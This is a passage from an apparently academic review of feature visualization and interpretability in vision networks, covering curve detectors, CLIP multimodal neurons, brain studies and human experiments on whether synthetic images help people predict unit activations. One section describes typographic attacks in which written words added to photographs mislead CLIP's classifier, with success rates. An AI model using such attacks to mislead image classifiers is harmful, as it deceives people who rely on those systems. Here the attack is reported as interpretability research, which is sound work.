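Gorton (2024) filled several of these gaps in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, measured the features' responses to the same kind of drawn curves, and found features for orientations that no single unit covers. One of the double curve detectors, unit 359, consisted mainly of two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. To test whether the leftover feature was a flaw in the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features.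 As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose, which suggests that the double-curve feature was a flaw in the autoencoder.

Each of these detectors is spread over several units, so researchers could not have found them by maximizing one unit at a time. The synthetic images of the ten units were accurate, but the set was missing these detectors.

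Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that even the longer list of separate detectors is misleading. They used an autoencoder in which each feature is a small group of numbers instead of a single number. One group of 16 numbers stayed active for curves of every orientation. They then measured how the group's contribution changed as a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, and split the change into periodic parts. The part that repeats once per turn accounts for 59% of the variance, the part that repeats twice for 18%, and the part that repeats three times for 12%.

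The part that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some curve units respond to both. In their account, the units and the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. If so, the synthetic image of a curve detector correctly shows one section of the range of orientations, but doesn't show that the sections are connected.

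### Units for people and ideas in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, consists of a vision network and a language network. OpenAI trained them on images and text from the internet so that an image and its caption give matching outputs. Some units in the vision network respond to things much more abstract than curves.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe these units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". By comparison, a unit for human faces in Inception-V1 responds to photographs but not significantly to drawings or text. The researchers took the name "multimodal neurons" from neuroscience, where a 2005 study found human brain cells that respond to one person in the same variety of forms. One cell responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle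 Berry and to her written name.

According to the contribution notes of Goh and colleagues, two of them first noticed the Spider-Man unit in natural exemplars, not synthetic images. To describe the units, the researchers then used synthetic images, natural exemplars and the English words that most activated each unit when presented as pictures. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units in the final convolutional layer to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and another 18% to be polysemantic. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the researchers used all three sources together, these figures do not measure how many units could be interpreted from synthetic images alone.

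At least one synthetic image contained information that the researchers did not have. An early image for a unit that responds to South Africa included the word "Imbewu", which they later learned was the title of a South African television drama. The word must have come from the network, because neither the researchers nor a regularizer could have supplied it.

A single image is a poor summary of a unit that responds to photographs, drawings and text. The optimization may show only one of them or blend them into nonsense. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a theme, such as faces or text. They began by training a simple classifier with weights w to recognize pictures of the theme from the activations g(x) in an earlier layer. They then maximized

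f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))),

where f(g(x)) is the activation of the chosen unit and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The second term rewards earlier activations that fit the theme and also raise the activation of the chosen unit. With the face theme, for example, the images for units that respond to emotions show smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces. Such an image can show which face activates a unit most. It is not evidence that the unit responds to faces more than to other things, because the researchers asked for a face. They also had trouble getting the method to work on the largest CLIP networks, for reasons they could not identify.

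### Labelled images across the range

The researchers tested their descriptions in much the same way as for curve detectors. They divided a unit's range of activations into equal intervals and sampled a fixed number of images from each. To fill the most extreme intervals, they had to run millions of images through the network. A person then sorted these images into categories without knowing the activations.

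One unit responds to Donald Trump. In a set of about 650 labelled images, more than 90% of those with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The unit also responds to caricatures of him and to his political slogans, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

This kind of test shows how often a strong activation means that the subject is present, but not how often the subject produces a strong activation, because images of any one person are rare and most images hardly activate the unit. To investigate this, the researchers searched the web for photographs of public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the unit's responses. Photographs of Trump activated it most.

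A unit that responds to East Africa gave a more complicated result. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images and found that the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium-strength activations, which are much more common, depended mostly on the ethnicity of the people pictured. The researchers suggest that every picture of a person contains weak evidence of a region in the person's ethnicity, while strong evidence such as a flag is rare.

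Feature visualization optimizes an input to maximize a unit's activation, so someone who relied on it alone would expect this unit to respond mainly to flags and names. An auditor checking the network for ethnic bias would have more reason to worry about the inputs that produce medium activations.

### Predicting the effect of written labels

If a unit responds to a written word as it responds to the object, writing the word on a picture of something else might change how the network classifies the picture. Goh and colleagues first tried this with handwritten labels on household objects, and the labels often changed the classification. They then automated the test by adding a short text at eight fixed positions to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a success when the top class became the intended one. Photographs that the network had already put in that class did not count.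 Without the added text, the network classified 74.2% of photographs correctly.

| Text added | Intended class | Average share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

In one example, adding the word "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua reduced the network's probability for "chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%, and the network gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

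Only some of these results came from studying units. The researchers found "shark" and "pizza" by trying the names of ImageNet classes. They found the texts for waste containers, Siamese cats and piggy banks by looking for units sensitive to particular words. The dollar signs are the most informative case, despite having the lowest success rate in the table, because they are not the name of anything in a photograph. The researchers chose the dollar signs because a unit that responds to piggy banks, which OpenAI describes as a finance neuron, also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign.

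The idea for the attack also drew on more than synthetic images. The contribution notes of Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read. He proposed the attack after it became clear that CLIP was using text to classify images.

The network has to choose one class for a picture that contains both a dog and a word, so it may still register the dog when an attack succeeds. Showing that the effect passes through the unit that suggested the text requires changing the unit itself. Goh and colleagues ran this kind of test on units related to emotions. They gave the network a blank image, raised the activation of one unit, and confirmed that the score of the corresponding emotion word increased. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports similar interventions in a language model that was trained on text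 alone before researchers connected it to images. Altering the model's multimodal units could remove concepts from the captions it wrote.

A search through individual units can also miss things the network represents in other ways. CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. But OpenAI found no unit for San Francisco, and the ability did not seem to break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city".

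### Images tested on brains

Neuroscientists test the images they make by activation maximization on real brains. They can't calculate the gradient of a brain cell's response, so they first train a model to predict the response to any picture, then optimize an image on the model. They show the image to the animal or person and measure the response. The image may not produce the predicted response, either because the model is inaccurate or because the optimization exploited its errors. Researchers studying an artificial network don't need this test because they can read off the activation directly.

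Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tested synthesized images on macaque monkeys in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They used the activations of one layer of an artificial network to predict responses in V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway. Their images drove the activity of the targeted V4 sites beyond its natural levels. Walker and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment on mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. Their images activated cells in the primary visual cortex more than control images did. They also contained more complex patterns than the simple striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for these cells. In this case, synthesis gave the researchers both a new hypothesis and the images to test it.

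Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) extended the approach to people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of people watching film clips. fMRI measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They ran the clips through Inception V3, a later version of Inception-V1, and reduced its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame. For each voxel, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the recorded response. This sum works like an extra unit at the end of the network, so they could maximize it by the usual method, with random transformations and 2,500 steps of search in Fourier space.

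The images for single voxels largely matched what neuroscientists already knew. Images for voxels in an early visual area showed high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that each voxel covers. Images for voxels in regions that respond to faces showed eyes and mouths.

Next, Shinkle and Lescroart made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. For both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person but only in the face region for the other. Shinkle and Lescroart then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four different people. The difference was significant in the face region, a body-responsive region, and an early visual area.

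The evidence is strong for the face region and mixed for the others. The researchers compared synthetic images only with each other, so the results do not show whether a synthetic face activates the face region as strongly as a photograph of a face does. They also judged by eye what the images depict. They confirmed with a scanner that certain images activate certain regions, but did not test which parts of an image were responsible.

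Shinkle and Lescroart also made images for voxels outside the well-established regions. In one patch of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head, the images looked like scenes, and another group had recently identified a scene-selective area in the same place. The images for a second patch looked like upright bodies. They describe that finding as new and say an experiment is needed to confirm it.

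## Do the images help people predict what a unit responds to?

Most people who use a feature visualization look at it and form an impression, whereas Cammarata and colleagues spent months establishing what ten curve detectors do. An accurate impression should help people predict how the unit will respond to new pictures. Borowski and colleagues tested this with their prediction task, in which people choose between two new photographs. Earlier experiments of this kind had dealt with explanations of a network's final decisions. As far as the researchers knew, theirs was the first to ask people to predict activations in the middle of a network.

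### How the prediction task works

Each trial concerns one channel of Inception-V1. In the fullest version, the screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly on the right and nine that activate it weakly on the left. Between them are two photographs, called queries, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the query that seems to activate the channel strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. There is no time limit.

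The references are either all synthetic or all natural. Borowski and colleagues made the synthetic ones with the procedure and settings of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They maximized the channel's average activation for one set and minimized it for the other, with an added term that rewards variety. The natural references and the queries came from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. In trials with nine references, the strongly activating query ranked between 91st and 110th of the 50,000, and the weakly activating one was among the bottom 20. They measured activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so "weakly activating" means that the channel's total is far below zero.

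They chose such extreme queries so that participants would do as well as possible and the scores would approximate an upper limit on how much the images can help. They tested channels from throughout the network to get a general result, and gave different participants different photographs so that the result would not depend on a few pictures.

Someone who guesses will be right half the time, which makes the raw scores look better than they are. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer in only 60% of trials. Guessing is also not the only baseline that matters, since people might do better than chance just by looking at the two queries. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore defines the utility of an explanation as

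P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

Borowski and colleagues measured the second term by running some trials without any references.

### Photographs beat synthetic images

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in Experiment I. They saw 45 channels spread over nine blocks of layers. Without references, their scores were close to chance. With synthetic images they chose correctly in 82% of trials, so the images helped. But natural exemplars, included only as a simple baseline, raised the score to 92%. The explanation utility was roughly 32 percentage points for synthetic images and 42 for natural exemplars. With natural exemplars, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and more often said they were very confident.

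Experiment II had 23 participants and 80 channels. It varied the number of reference images and whether participants saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones. The table gives the scores that Borowski and colleagues report in their text, with a margin of two standard errors.

| Experiment | References shown | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| I | nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
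| II | nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| II | one strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Participants scored higher with natural exemplars than with synthetic images in all four conditions of Experiment II. They scored 73% with a single photograph and 72% with eighteen synthetic images. Scores rose for both kinds of image when participants saw more of them or also saw weakly activating images, but they rose more for natural exemplars. With one synthetic image, participants scored 64%, which on the guessing model above means they knew the answer in 28% of trials. This result matters in practice because publications often show a unit's visualization as a single picture.

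The scores for natural images hardly changed between the two experiments, while the score for synthetic images fell by ten points under the same presentation. It is not clear why. Experiment II used mostly different channels and left out the hand-picked ones that made up a fifth of the channels in Experiment I. It also included people with no background in the subject, but they did about as well as the experts. The 82% reported in the paper's abstract is therefore a high estimate of how well synthetic images work, even for Inception-V1.

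### Experts, hand-picked channels and first impressions

Experiment II had 10 expert and 13 non-expert participants. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with natural exemplars than with synthetic images. Among the experts in Experiment I, computational neuroscientists did about as well as machine learning researchers, although many of the neuroscientists probably knew similar images from work on animals. Experience with networks apparently doesn't help people interpret the synthetic images, at least in this task.

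Kriegeskorte had worried that the units shown in publications are unusually easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues tested this by including nine hand-picked channels in Experiment I, seven from a selection of especially interpretable ones in *Feature Visualization* and two they chose themselves. Participants scored slightly higher on these nine than on randomly chosen channels. The difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or natural exemplars (p = 0.59) alone, but it was when the analysis combined them (p = 0.035). With ten participants and nine hand-picked channels, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it rules out only a large one. Natural exemplars helped participants more than synthetic images did, even on the hand-picked channels.

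Participants did fairly well in most layers, and their performance didn't steadily rise or fall from early to late layers. It varied much more between individual channels. The easy channels seemed to involve clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs against humans or round shapes against angular ones. For the channel that was hardest with synthetic images, only four of the ten participants chose correctly, but nine did with natural exemplars. For the channel that was hardest with natural exemplars, four chose correctly with those and nine with synthetic images. So the average advantage of natural exemplars doesn't hold for every unit, though ten answers per channel is too few to say how often synthetic images are better.

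The researchers also asked participants to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitive they found the synthetic images as an explanation of the photographs. The ratings, which covered three channels from the selection in *Feature Visualization*, varied greatly from person to person and averaged near zero. Some participants called the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling about them was more reliable than further thought. When the researchers looked through the trials afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not say how the participants had done it.

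### Matching pictures without understanding the unit

One explanation is that participants can do the task without working out what the unit responds to. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the question as "which image at the center is more similar to those at the right side", which participants can answer by comparing colours or subjects. Participants reported relying on colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects.

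This may favour natural exemplars. Suppose again that a unit responds to the hulls of boats. Its natural exemplars show boats on water, and so does the strongly activating query, because both come from the images in the dataset that activate the unit most. A participant who thinks the unit responds to water will still choose the right photograph. A synthetic image that showed only hulls would explain the unit better, but participants would not score higher with it, and they might score lower because it looks less like the query.

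Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the queries are also natural. They replied that the task reflects the purpose of explanations, which is to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs. They also argued that synthetic images are supposed to isolate what a unit is sensitive to, and that if they did so in a way that helped people, they should have done better on photographs.

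The reply works if the aim is to predict activations for photographs like those in ImageNet, where someone who treats water as a sign of boats will usually be right. It works less well if the aim is to find what causes the activation, because the task doesn't separate causes from things that usually appear with them. To separate them, the queries would have to include photographs of boats in a dry dock and of water without boats. A later experiment with partly covered photographs came closer to testing causes. Borowski and colleagues also took all their queries from the same dataset as the natural exemplars, so their results don't show how well either kind of image helps people predict activations for unusual photographs.

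The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. The researchers tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once a synthetic image reached the photographs' activation level, but the resulting images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The patterns that make a feature visualization interpretable therefore seem to emerge only at activations far above those of ordinary photographs. Participants who see the finished images have to extrapolate to much lower activations, whereas natural exemplars produce activations in nearly the same range as the strongly activating queries.

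Borowski and colleagues also note that they tested only one visualization method on one network, with query images at the extremes of activation, and that the scores don't measure how useful the images are for other purposes, such as comparing networks. Inattention does not explain the lower scores with synthetic images, because participants missed only 2 of 180 trials with an obvious answer in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second.

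### Nine networks and 76,000 answers

Inception-V1 is small and old, and researchers had tuned the standard procedure for it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the prediction task on nine networks, ranging from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million. Four others were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, a wider version of it, DenseNet-201, and a ResNet-50 also trained to resist adversarial examples. The remaining three were a vision transformer and two CLIP networks (a ResNet-50 and a transformer). The CLIP networks had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.

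The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 answers passed all quality checks. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly chose 84 units for each network and kind of reference, and collected answers from 30 people per unit. The references were always nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. The queries were again images that activated the unit most strongly or most weakly, this time from ImageNet's training set.

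The usual settings for synthetic images did not carry over to the other networks, or sometimes even between units in the same layer. Because fixed settings would have favoured some networks, the researchers ran at least 2,500 steps for each unit and continued until the gradients stopped shrinking. They also searched for the strongest reward for variety at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as much as every photograph in the dataset. They left out the two transformers, so the results for synthetic images cover only the seven convolutional networks. The only available procedure for transformers added large amounts of noise during the search, which they considered close to trying images at random, and without the noise the images were unintelligible.

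Participants shown natural exemplars scored about 80% for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and the researchers considered none of them large enough to matter in practice. If anything, participants scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the transformers than on Inception-V1. Neither more weights nor more training data made units easier to predict.

Participants did worse with synthetic images than with natural exemplars on all seven networks, so the main finding of Borowski and colleagues holds beyond Inception-V1. In a later plot of these data, the average scores for synthetic images fall between roughly 55% and 75%. These scores tended to be lower for networks that classify ImageNet more accurately, but scores for natural exemplars did not show this pattern. With synthetic images, participants scored highest on Inception-V1 and on a ResNet-50 that resists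 adversarial examples. Their scores on the resistant ResNet-50 were significantly higher than on the ordinary one, which fits the idea that gradient ascent produces less adversarial noise on a resistant network. Even for that network, though, natural exemplars were far more helpful.

Participants were right more often when they rated their confidence higher, for almost all of the networks with natural exemplars but for at most two with synthetic images. People who use synthetic images therefore have little sense of when those images are misleading them, and a researcher who trusts only the visualizations that seem clear may not gain much accuracy.

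Units that were easy with one kind of reference were also not consistently easy with the other. The two scores were moderately correlated in only a few of the networks. This agrees with the two opposite cases in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, and it means that a clear set of photographs for a unit is weak evidence that its synthetic images are informative.

### What happens with less extreme photographs

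Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They kept the same references but took the queries from the 99th and 1st percentiles of a unit's activations instead of the extremes. This was a small change, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do.

Scores with natural exemplars dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to 50%. The researchers also tested natural exemplars, but not synthetic images, at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where scores continued to fall. Units that had been easy with the extreme queries did not reliably stay easy with the harder ones.

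The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to different things at the top of its activation range than slightly below it, because the reference images would then illustrate the wrong behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 randomly chosen units of Inception-V1 and found that the distribution of each unit's activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of photographs at the top. This makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. CLIP's unit for East Africa responds to flags at the top of its range and to people's appearance further down, and such a shift need not produce a second peak.

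Either way, for these two networks, synthetic images helped people recognize the most extreme photographs but barely helped with less extreme ones that were still far from ordinary. Two photographs picked at random usually differ much less in activation than the queries in the harder task did, so there is no reason to expect the images to help with them. The experiment did not include Inception-V1, where synthetic images work better to begin with and might still have helped somewhat on the harder task.

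This is the most serious result against the claim that feature visualizations help people predict what a unit responds to. Natural exemplars also lost much of their value under the same small change, which qualifies their success. Cammarata and colleagues could describe what their curve detectors do at medium and low activations because they had looked at photographs from the whole range. In the prediction task, neither the visualizations nor the exemplars give people that information.

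### Replacing the participants with a program

At these rates, testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore wrote a program to replace the human participants in the test. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look, which other researchers had adjusted to match human judgements.

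Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references for a unit and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and the images in E. The program calculates how much more a query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the query that really activates the unit more and q⁻ the other one, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

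p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The researchers fitted the constant α to 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

The program's scores closely track human scores. Across the networks and levels of difficulty in the 2023 data, the correlation between their averages was 0.98. For individual units, it was 0.80. Human scores for single units are noisy because each one comes from about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82.

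They then tested the program on units that people had not yet rated, selecting the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from Inception-V1 and ResNet-50. The program predicted an average of 99% for the high-scoring units in both networks, and 63% and 59% for the low-scoring ones. Answers from 236 participants came close to these predictions, and results for random units fell in between.

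A high score on the prediction task does not prove that anyone has understood the unit. The program only compares how pictures look, without using concepts such as curves or hulls, yet it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as the noise in the human data allows. People may still solve the task differently, because units with a clear subject would be easy under either strategy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same program, with the same settings, to the human data on synthetic images. Its average score for each network again correlated closely with the human average (0.95). It scored only about 55% to 70%, so synthetic references are less useful even to a program that only compares pictures. We would expect this if much of the advantage of natural exemplars comes from their resemblance to the queries, but DreamSim may also be worse at judging images so unlike photographs.

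The main application used only natural exemplars. The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Average scores ranged from about 80% to 91%, with Inception-V1 scoring highest. Most research on feature visualization has used Inception-V1, which may be an unusually easy case, so its findings may not carry over fully to other networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Much of the difference between networks came from a group of units scoring near 50% that some networks have and others lack.

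When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training, its score rose to about 93% after one pass through the data and then declined as its accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns to detect simple things such as colours, which people can easily recognize, and later replaces these detectors with more complex ones. Even before training, with random weights, the score was well above 50%, apparently because many units responded to colour. A unit can therefore score well just because it responds to something simple, whether or not that response is useful to the network.

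### Guessing by elimination

Participants can also succeed by ruling out the wrong query. Several participants in the first study said that the weakly activating images were crucial to their decisions. If those images all show corn and one of the queries shows corn, a participant can infer that the other query is the answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It repeated the natural version of the 2023 task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Participants scored significantly above chance for both models, with 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials)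 and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants, 1,840 trials).

In the 2023 experiment, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. However, the transformer score was 27 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Participants could achieve 10 of ResNet-50's 33 points above chance without any useful example of what activates the unit.

Elimination is fair if the aim is prediction, because knowing what lowers a unit's activation is knowledge about the unit. But it is a problem if the score is meant to measure how well people understand what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues ran this check only with photographs, so we don't know how much of the score with synthetic images comes from elimination. Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of natural exemplars, because they also outperformed synthetic images in Experiment II of Borowski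 and colleagues when participants saw no weakly activating images.

Recent experiments have moved away from comparing the two kinds of image. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a version of the task in which people match clusters of 24 photographs, with no synthetic images, and the human study of the newer method MACO in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used partly covered photographs. Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two queries, so participants could not answer by eliminating the wrong one. They showed participants a synthetic image made with MACO, nine natural exemplars, and heatmaps marking where in each exemplar the feature was active. Participants then saw one new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words.

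The experiment tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, and the analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The median score for clicking, where 50 is chance, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained in the ordinary way on labelled pictures. People can thus tell quite well where a feature is active when they are given all three kinds of explanation together. The design does not show how much the synthetic image contributed, and the earlier results suggest that most of the information came from the photographs.

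Confidence was again a poor predictor of performance. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features in words, although DINOv2 had the lowest score in the clicking task. Their descriptions also agreed with one another less for DINOv2 than for any other network.

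## Do the images show what causes a unit to respond?

Photographs of boats nearly always show both a hull and water, so a person who mistakes a boat-hull detector for a water detector can still do well on the prediction task of Borowski and colleagues. Synthetic images are supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. To test whether they do, researchers need questions that someone who has made the mistake would get wrong.

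### The argument for synthetic images

If the natural images that most activate a unit are all dog faces, the unit may be responding to the whole face or only to the eyes. According to the method's developers, the unit's synthetic image should show which, because the optimization adds only what raises the activation.

*Feature Visualization* illustrates this with three units in layer mixed4a. The photographs suggest that the units detect baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while the synthetic images suggest stripes, snouts and a fluffy texture. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues use photographs to check how a unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else.

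The most noticeable thing in an image may not be the main cause of the unit's activation, even if everything in the image raises it. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 of mixed4a, whose ordinary synthetic image shows eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers added a term that rewards variety, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur, and found that it also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, they warn that the extra term can make unrelated things appear, including eyes.

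"Cause" here means anything that affects the unit, even if it is irrelevant to the object. For example, Mordvintsev and colleagues visualized a dumbbell output. If arms raise that output's activation, an accurate image should include an arm.

Görgün and colleagues object that images made by activation maximization also include things that merely accompany the cause. The image for a unit that responds to part of an animal's face, for instance, might include grass because the training photographs showed animals outdoors. The researchers show that a channel can respond to the background of a photograph without contributing to the response of an ear detector. This explains why their own method, which imitates the activations that photographs produce, needs a correction for relevance. It doesn't explain why gradient ascent would draw grass, because grass that doesn't affect a unit doesn't affect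 its gradient either. Irrelevant grass would have to come from another source, such as an image generator.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, drew a testable prediction from the argument. Someone who knows what causes an effect should be able to say what happens without the cause. If synthetic images show that a unit responds to eyes, people who see them should expect its activation to fall when the eyes are covered but change little when the muzzle is covered. People who see only photographs of dog faces should find this harder to predict. Comments on the earlier prediction study prompted the experiment, and the researchers' project page names Chris Olah among the commenters.

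They took a photograph x that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the picture. The square had the average colour of the pixels beneath it. Writing x_p for the photograph with the square at position p, they calculated a(x_p) for every position and kept two copies:

the copy with the highest a(x_p), and the copy with the lowest a(x_p).

Participants saw the two copies side by side and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. The instructions described the more activating copy as the image that a machine "favoured", so participants didn't need to know anything about neural networks.

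This design removes two shortcuts from the earlier task. Both copies come from the same photograph, so participants can't choose by matching the general subject or colours to the reference images. The reference images also all activate the unit strongly, so participants can't use weakly activating ones to rule out a wrong answer.

The experiment used 18 randomly chosen units of Inception-V1, two from each of nine layers, with ten pairs of covered photographs per unit. The main results come from 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who passed the quality checks. Each saw one kind of reference image and answered one question about each unit. The two lead researchers also answered every question in every condition, to estimate how well a person could do. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly, so their scores are not independent evidence.

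| Reference images | Crowdsourced participants | Two experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| nine natural exemplars | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| five natural exemplars and four synthetic images | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| nine natural exemplars, blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| none | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The margins are two standard errors. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images instead of 67%, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Among the crowdsourced participants, only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

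Synthetic images therefore raised the score by only seven points, give or take about five. Under the guessing model used for the prediction task, participants knew the answer in 34% of trials with synthetic images and in 20% without any images. Natural exemplars helped just as much, although they supposedly can't separate causes from features that usually appear with them. Showing both kinds of image together, as researchers often do, gave no further advantage.

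### Rules that need no reference images

People scored 60% without references, so they can partly guess which region of a photograph matters. Zimmermann and colleagues tested some simple rules for making this guess. Choosing the copy whose square lies farther from the centre was right 49% of the time. Choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch, such as plain sky, was right 63% of the time. Choosing the copy whose square hides the less eye-catching region, according to a model of where people look, was right 61% of the time.

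For another rule, three of the researchers judged which square hid less of the main object. Their average score was 63%, with random guesses used in the roughly one third of trials where the main object was unclear. A majority vote of the three scored 70%, higher than any crowdsourced group. Voting usually improves a group's accuracy, so that comparison favours the rule, but participants who saw synthetic images still scored only four points above the researchers' individual average.

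The groups had similar scores, but their members agreed with each other to different degrees. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.14 between participants who saw synthetic images, 0.33 between those who saw natural exemplars and 0.28 between those who saw no references. Two people who are each right 67% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree in 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of trials, which gives a kappa of about 0.12. The participants who saw synthetic images were close to this. The other two groups agreed far more than their accuracy explains, so they probably shared many of their mistakes.

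This fits the idea that people tend to choose whatever looks important in a photograph, and that synthetic images weaken this tendency. But participants would have agreed on the right answers if the images had made the cause obvious. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use natural images more consistently because those images are more familiar.

### Could the test have found an advantage?

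Careless participants are an unlikely explanation for the equal scores, because crowdsourced participants did show a large difference on the earlier prediction task. When the researchers ran that task online, with 130 people per condition, participants scored 84% with natural exemplars and 65% with synthetic images.

The comparison is also somewhat favorable to synthetic images, because natural exemplars lost their 19-point lead when both queries came from the same photograph. As the earlier results suggested, much of that lead may have come from the exemplars resembling the queries. However, the two tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the new one had no weakly activating references.

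The results with blurred exemplars raise a more serious doubt about the test. The researchers left one patch of each photograph sharp, placed where it kept the unit's activation as high as possible. These references nearly showed participants the cause in nine photographs, yet participants did no better with them. Perhaps people can't recognize the same cause in a tenth photograph, or perhaps the questions were too hard for any reference images to help much. The experiment had no group that already knew what a unit responds to, so we don't know how well such people would score. If they would score about 70%, the test had little room to show an advantage.

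Some questions were hard because the two squares had similar effects. Participants tended to be more accurate when the two copies' activations differed more, relative to the activation of the uncovered photograph. Accuracy also varied greatly between units. Participants did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but their accuracy was close to chance on many units and clearly below chance on one.

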